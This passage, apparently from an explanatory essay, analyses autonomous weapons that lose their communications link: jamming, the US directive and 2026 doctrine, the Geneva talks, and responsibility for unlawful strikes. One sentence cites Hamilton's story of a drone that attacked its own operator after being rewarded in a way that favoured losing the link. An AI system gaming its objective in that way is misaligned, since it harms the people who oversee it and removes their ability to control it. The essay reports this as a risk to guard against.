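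The chance of losing the link depends partly on what the weapon is programmed to do when the link fails. If the radio failed on 2 percent of flights in peacetime tests, an army might conclude that having the aircraft turn back would disrupt few missions. Once the enemy learns that jamming makes the aircraft turn back, the radio may fail on most flights.

Two zones of jamming over Kyiv block Russian Shahed drones that depend on satellite navigation or radio, but autonomous ones still get through, according to UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*, which quotes the Ukrainian defence adviser Serhii Beskrestnov. Beskrestnov has also warned that Russia's Geran drones can navigate by comparing the ground with stored images, as Murdoch (2026) reported in October in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google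 map imagery*.

Both reports rely on the same adviser, and the first comes from a government-backed outlet, so they are weak evidence of how many drones get through. A drone that navigates by stored images also doesn't necessarily choose its own target. But the reports suggest that jamming has pushed at least one army towards weapons that need less contact with people, as we would expect from the dilemma.

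An army can reduce what the enemy gains from jamming without giving up recall. If the aircraft may finish attacks on approved targets, and half of them have reached that stage when the jamming starts, a jammer saves three launchers instead of six. A second radio on another frequency, or a cable on short flights, would reduce the gain further and keep a person in contact with the aircraft. Jamming is also risky for the enemy, because a jammer reveals its position when it transmits.

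None of this removes the conflict between the two rules. If the aircraft stops, it leaves the soldiers and civilians whom the launcher threatens at risk, but if it continues, it endangers people who live near the launcher and had no part in either side's decision to jam or to attack. Letting software act more freely without a link can also reward it for losing the link, as in Hamilton's story of the drone that attacked its own operator.

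Continuing the mission is easiest to defend at sea or over open desert, where conditions change slowly and few civilians are nearby. It is hardest to defend for the launcher beside the houses. If the flight there takes half an hour, the commander's 20-minute limit will expire on the way unless someone can check the area again and send the aircraft the result. The enemy may know this, park its launchers beside houses and jam communications there. That would violate the enemy's duties to the residents, but the attacker would still owe them the same care.

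## Who sets the limits, and what do the rules now require?

A commander can give the aircraft a 20-minute limit, but her government decides which autonomous weapons she may use and how engineers must test them. The law of war also limits what she may do with them, though no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. In 2026, states argued in Geneva over whether to write one, while the United States ordered a revision of its own policy.

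### What the American directive demands

The U.S. Department of Defense's 2023 directive sets no casualty limit, error rate or maximum search time. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't define "appropriate". Officials could decide that a commander exercises enough judgment over the aircraft by approving a search area and a type of target before take-off.

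The testing rules require "sufficient confidence" that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures, so trials in an empty desert without jamming or decoys wouldn't be enough. Testers must also look for behaviour nobody anticipated, and check after each software change that the safety features still work. Before the weapon enters service, they must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, although a correction can't reach an aircraft already out of contact.

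Most new autonomous weapons need senior approval twice, before formal development and again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times, along with the under secretary for research the first time and the under secretary for acquisition the second. A modified weapon needs new approval if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved.

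Some weapons are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that protect staffed bases or crewed ships and vehicles from sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming

The exemptions for autonomous weapons cover only attacks on objects, so a weapon that selects people as targets needs the review. The aircraft in the example would also need it, because it hunts launchers rather than defending something.

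The exemptions depend on how officials intend to use a weapon. A gun that defends an uncrewed ship may be exempt because an operator is supposed to supervise it remotely. If jamming cuts off that operator, the gun may keep firing, although no senior official has reviewed it for unsupervised use.

Before development, the officials must verify that the weapon's design and planned use together account for "risks to non-targets, consistent with commander and operator intent". This requirement comes closer than anything else in the directive to the subject of the earlier sections. Designers must consider the houses beside the launcher, but giving harm to them a weight in a score might satisfy the requirement, just as a hard cap would. Because the requirement refers to intent, it also depends on how much harm the commander is willing to accept.

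This requirement is part of the senior review, so weapons exempt from that review don't have to meet it. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". The duties to test the weapon and obey the law of war still apply after a waiver, but the senior officials no longer have to verify that they have been met. An army that is losing a war can claim an urgent need, and it will also be the most tempted to use a weapon that hasn't been fully tested.

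### Why minimising failure doesn't mean never firing

The directive defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives".

Some qualification of this kind is unavoidable. A weapon that never fires has no risk of hitting the wrong vehicle, so a literal duty to minimise that risk would prohibit every weapon. Holding fire can also lead to deaths, as in the example of the launcher aimed at a town. But the definition balances errors against mission success, so somebody has to decide how many errors a success is worth.

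Suppose engineers offer two versions of the aircraft's software, and testers fly each on 1,000 simulated missions. These numbers are invented.

| | Cautious version | Bold version |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 200 | 600 |
| Launchers hit | 199 | 594 |
| Wrong vehicles hit | 1 | 6 |

The cautious version makes fewer mistakes in total and fewer per attack. The bold one hits 395 more launchers but also five more wrong vehicles, or 79 more launchers for each extra mistake. Reviewers could approve either version under the directive because it gives no figure for an acceptable error rate. The directive requires the under secretary for research to oversee the development of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. If the department published those thresholds, outsiders could judge whether "acceptable" meant one wrong vehicle in 100 attacks or one in 10,000.

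An unintended attack includes collateral damage only when the damage is unacceptable and goes beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. If a commander lawfully accepts four civilian deaths and the strike kills four, the weapon has not failed by this definition. A department could therefore report a low failure rate and still be killing many civilians.

### What changed in Washington in 2026

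The Pentagon revised its doctrine for choosing targets in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the unclassified but unpublished document, and NDTV carried Bloomberg's report. In a new chapter on the future, the Pentagon expects a move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It also says the speed of future wars may require "completely autonomous systems".

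The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight. It says the moral and legal dilemmas require "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't supply them. A Joint Staff spokesperson listed a stronger focus on reducing civilian harm among the main changes.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a person is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets on its own. This describes current practice, which the 2023 directive doesn't require and the April doctrine envisions going beyond. Human monitoring would also do little for the aircraft in the example, because the monitoring ends when the radio fails.

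Weaver (2026), in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*, reported on 8 June that President Trump had ordered the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster. His June memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the 2023 directive. That deadline had passed by late September, but Blycha and colleagues had found no public sign of a new version by November. The 2023 directive therefore remains the latest publicly known version.

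A new directive could change the definitions as well as the review. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) favours updating them. Small changes to the definitions could have large effects, because they determine which weapons need senior approval. If officials counted the aircraft as semi-autonomous because a commander had chosen its search area, it would avoid the review.

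The Pentagon is also planning a new headquarters for drones and robots, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes an order of 30 November that calls for a commander to be nominated by 7 January 2027 and a first operating capability by 1 October. The new command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the defence secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

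The command's approved mission, as Vincent quotes it, is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" rapidly and win "the cost exchange". Testing and civilian harm don't appear in that passage. The command may still attend to both, since the 2023 directive obliges every combatant commander to use autonomous weapons in line with their testing and approval. But the command's leaders will have schedules to meet, and the department that sets those schedules can also grant the waivers.

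### What other governments and one AI developer say

At the Geneva talks, Russia's delegate accepted that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but said each state should decide what form that control takes, according to a United Nations transcript. He saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and argued that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. He named no procedure by which Russia reviews such weapons, so outsiders have little to check its conduct against. The American directive is vague in places, but it names the officials who must approve a weapon and the points they must verify.

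The delegate from Türkiye, whose industry makes the Kargu-2 drone, said that references to control and judgement "should not be read as requiring constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to another United Nations transcript. Türkiye also reads the agreed text as permitting autonomous functions within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. The aircraft could meet that condition, since its commander authorised the search before it lost contact.

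Companies as well as governments set limits. The AI company Anthropic supplies models for the Pentagon's classified networks, and the department has used them in operations against Iran. NDTV reports that the two had a dispute over the company's restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, considers the technology not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons", and the company insists that people should make the final decision to use force.

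This limit is stricter than the directive, which allows a weapon to select its own targets once officials have approved it. But it covers less, because a company can set terms only for its own models, and an army can buy from someone else or use models that anyone may download. A vehicle-recognition program small enough to run on an aircraft may not come from a company like Anthropic. The limit also does little to restrict a model that ranks targets for an officer who spends 20 seconds approving each one, because a person still makes the final decision.

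Amodei's argument from reliability may no longer apply once models improve. The case for a human decision doesn't depend on reliability in the same way, because a person, unlike a program, can be held responsible for a death.

### What the expert group agreed

The non-binding report that the Geneva expert group adopted on 4 September 2026 is the closest thing states have to a common position. Its chair outlined the contents to delegates a week later, according to the United Nations. The report affirms that the law of war applies to these weapons and requires control and human judgement to keep their use lawful. It also specifies how people exercise that control, lists measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, and addresses responsibility.

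Limits on time, area and types of target matter most for an aircraft out of contact. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the CCW GGE on LAWS had already listed such limits in 2023. Its December 2025 draft covered the types of target, the duration and geographical scope of an operation, and the number of attacks. Negotiators kept changing the text until the last night. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a draft report from 7 July and a revision from 3 September. The December draft therefore shows what states were discussing, but it is not a reliable guide to the exact wording they adopted.

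The American requirements mention time and area but not the number of attacks. Adding a limit on that number would be useful because it would cap how many wrong strikes a single recognition fault can cause.

Some of the late changes concerned single words. The chair removed a paragraph that Austria said had dealt with manufacturing, among other matters. He told delegates that some states refused "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but that "should" risked weakening existing duties, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He also changed a requirement that people understand how a weapon will behave. Because that is hard to ensure, the revised draft required only that people *can* understand it. An army might meet that standard by providing a good manual, even if the commander never read it.

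Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the affirmation of human control and the restrictions on weapons that can't comply with the law. It calls the final text "significantly watered down" and blames states including Russia and the United States. The text no longer refers to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability.

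The shorter text's omission of predictability and reliability is serious for a weapon without a communications link. A commander who can't intervene has to rely on her forecast of what the weapon will do, and that forecast is worthless if the weapon's behaviour is unpredictable. The omission of design and development matters too, because she can't repair bad software by choosing a smaller search area. Supporters of the shorter text could reasonably argue that these duties follow from the law anyway, since nobody can direct an unpredictable weapon only at lawful targets, but the text leaves each state to draw that conclusion for itself.

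In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) had urged states to keep the draft's definition and prohibitions, and recommended two further rules for a future treaty. One would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target human beings directly. The other would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature.

A missile launcher is a military objective by nature, but a farmhouse is one only while soldiers use it to fight. Under the second rule, an autonomous weapon could therefore never attack the farmhouse, even when a human pilot lawfully could. The rule would remove a judgement that depends heavily on context from the software's task. It wouldn't prevent the aircraft from mistaking a lorry for a launcher, or protect families living next to a real launcher.

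### From "negotiate" to "develop"

More than half of the convention's parties supported treaty negotiations going into November's review conference. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) counted 40 countries calling for new law that year. In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). By September 2026, Human Rights Watch counted 76 countries in favour of negotiations, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties.

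This convention works by consensus, so a majority can't decide anything. Human Rights Watch held Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for blocking negotiations at the previous review conference, in 2021. A US proposal for a voluntary code of conduct won little support there.

Russia and the United States still prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. The United States also sought flexibility in the September text on how people exercise judgement. The advantage of national rules is that a government can fit them to its own weapons and correct them quickly, though it can also loosen them just as fast. For example, the Pentagon dropped its rule on lost communications in 2023 without needing any other state to agree.

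Austria argued the opposite at a preparatory meeting in September. Its delegate warned that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law, and that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would solve nothing. Before the conference, Human Rights Watch (2026) announced that it, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Stop Killer Robots' list of weapons to ban includes those that target people and those that people can't meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

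NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries at the conference, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a binding agreement. Around 100 countries supported binding rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *'Killer robots'*. The organisers had to cancel some formal meetings because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. The delegates finished on Saturday 21 November.

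The expert group now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews. Its mandate uses the word "develop" because some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", the conference president explained in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed a call in a General Assembly committee the month before to negotiate an instrument.

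This is more than states managed in 2021, when they agreed only to consider proposals during ten days of meetings. But a state that opposes a treaty can block it in 2028 as easily as it did in 2026, and the mandate does not restrict any weapon in the meantime.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the convention, as states did with landmines and cluster munitions. That would probably produce stricter rules sooner. But the United States and Russia have joined neither of those treaties and might well stay out of this one, which would leave some of the largest makers of autonomous weapons unbound. How useful the treaty would be depends on whether it still made those countries more cautious, which nobody can know beforehand.

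### Who answers for an unlawful strike?

Suppose the commander orders the aircraft to attack no later than 20 minutes after the last check for civilians. An engineer writes the software so that the 20 minutes start when the link fails, but the images from that check are already 15 minutes old by then. The aircraft attacks 35 minutes after the check and kills a family that has just arrived.

The aircraft can't be held responsible for this. An earlier chair of the Geneva talks proposed as common ground that the law of war binds states, parties to conflicts and individuals, "not machines", according to Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots agrees, and in *Box V* (2026) it welcomed a passage in the draft under which nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. Neither statement identifies which person is responsible.

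The state is the easiest to hold responsible. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, whichever member made the mistake, and may have to pay compensation if it breaks the rules. The family's relatives would still have to show a violation, perhaps that the army failed to test the time limit properly. An accident after proper precautions may break no rule, because whether an attack is lawful depends on what people had good reason to expect.

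Convicting a person is much harder, because war crimes generally require intent and knowledge. The commander intended a lawful attack and didn't know about the coding error, and the engineer was careless but may never have heard of the valley. Article 28 of the Rome Statute can make a commander liable for crimes by forces under her control if she should have known of them and failed to act, but only if one of those people committed a crime. When several people each control part of an attack, it may kill civilians unlawfully even though none of them had the knowledge a court would require.

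The revised American targeting doctrine, as NDTV quotes it, makes commanders responsible for "the priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their area and for following the law. The rule is clear and gives commanders a reason to ask hard questions before they launch. Applied without exceptions, though, it would punish this commander for a fault she could not have found. Devitt's view that a commander given only part of the facts can't be fully responsible seems fairer. The commander should answer for launching the aircraft and for the limits she chose, and the people who built, tested and approved the software should answer for whether it applied those limits.

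| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | What investigators would need |
|---|---|---|
| The commander accepted too much harm | The commander and her legal adviser | The order, and what she knew when she gave it |
| The software applied the time limit wrongly | The engineer and the testers | The software version and the test results |
| Testers never tried the weapon in smoke | The testers and the officials who approved it | The test plan and the record of the approval |
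| The map showed a school as a barracks | The intelligence staff | The map file and the reports behind it |
| Civilians arrived after the last check | Perhaps nobody, if the time limit was reasonable | The sensor record and the reasons for the limit |

An army can reprimand an officer, dismiss an engineer or cancel a contract for carelessness that falls well short of a crime. It could also require one named official to sign for the whole chain, from the commander's order to the code that carries it out. That person would have a strong reason to check that the 20 minutes start at the right moment.

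These rules depend on evidence. The U.S. Department of Defense requires autonomous weapons to use technology and data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain. According to Human Rights Watch, the UN text no longer refers to traceability or explainability. An aircraft that returns to base brings its records back, but a drone that explodes on its target destroys them. For those drones, the army has to store the order, the map and the exact software before launch, and someone outside the chain of command has to be able to request them.
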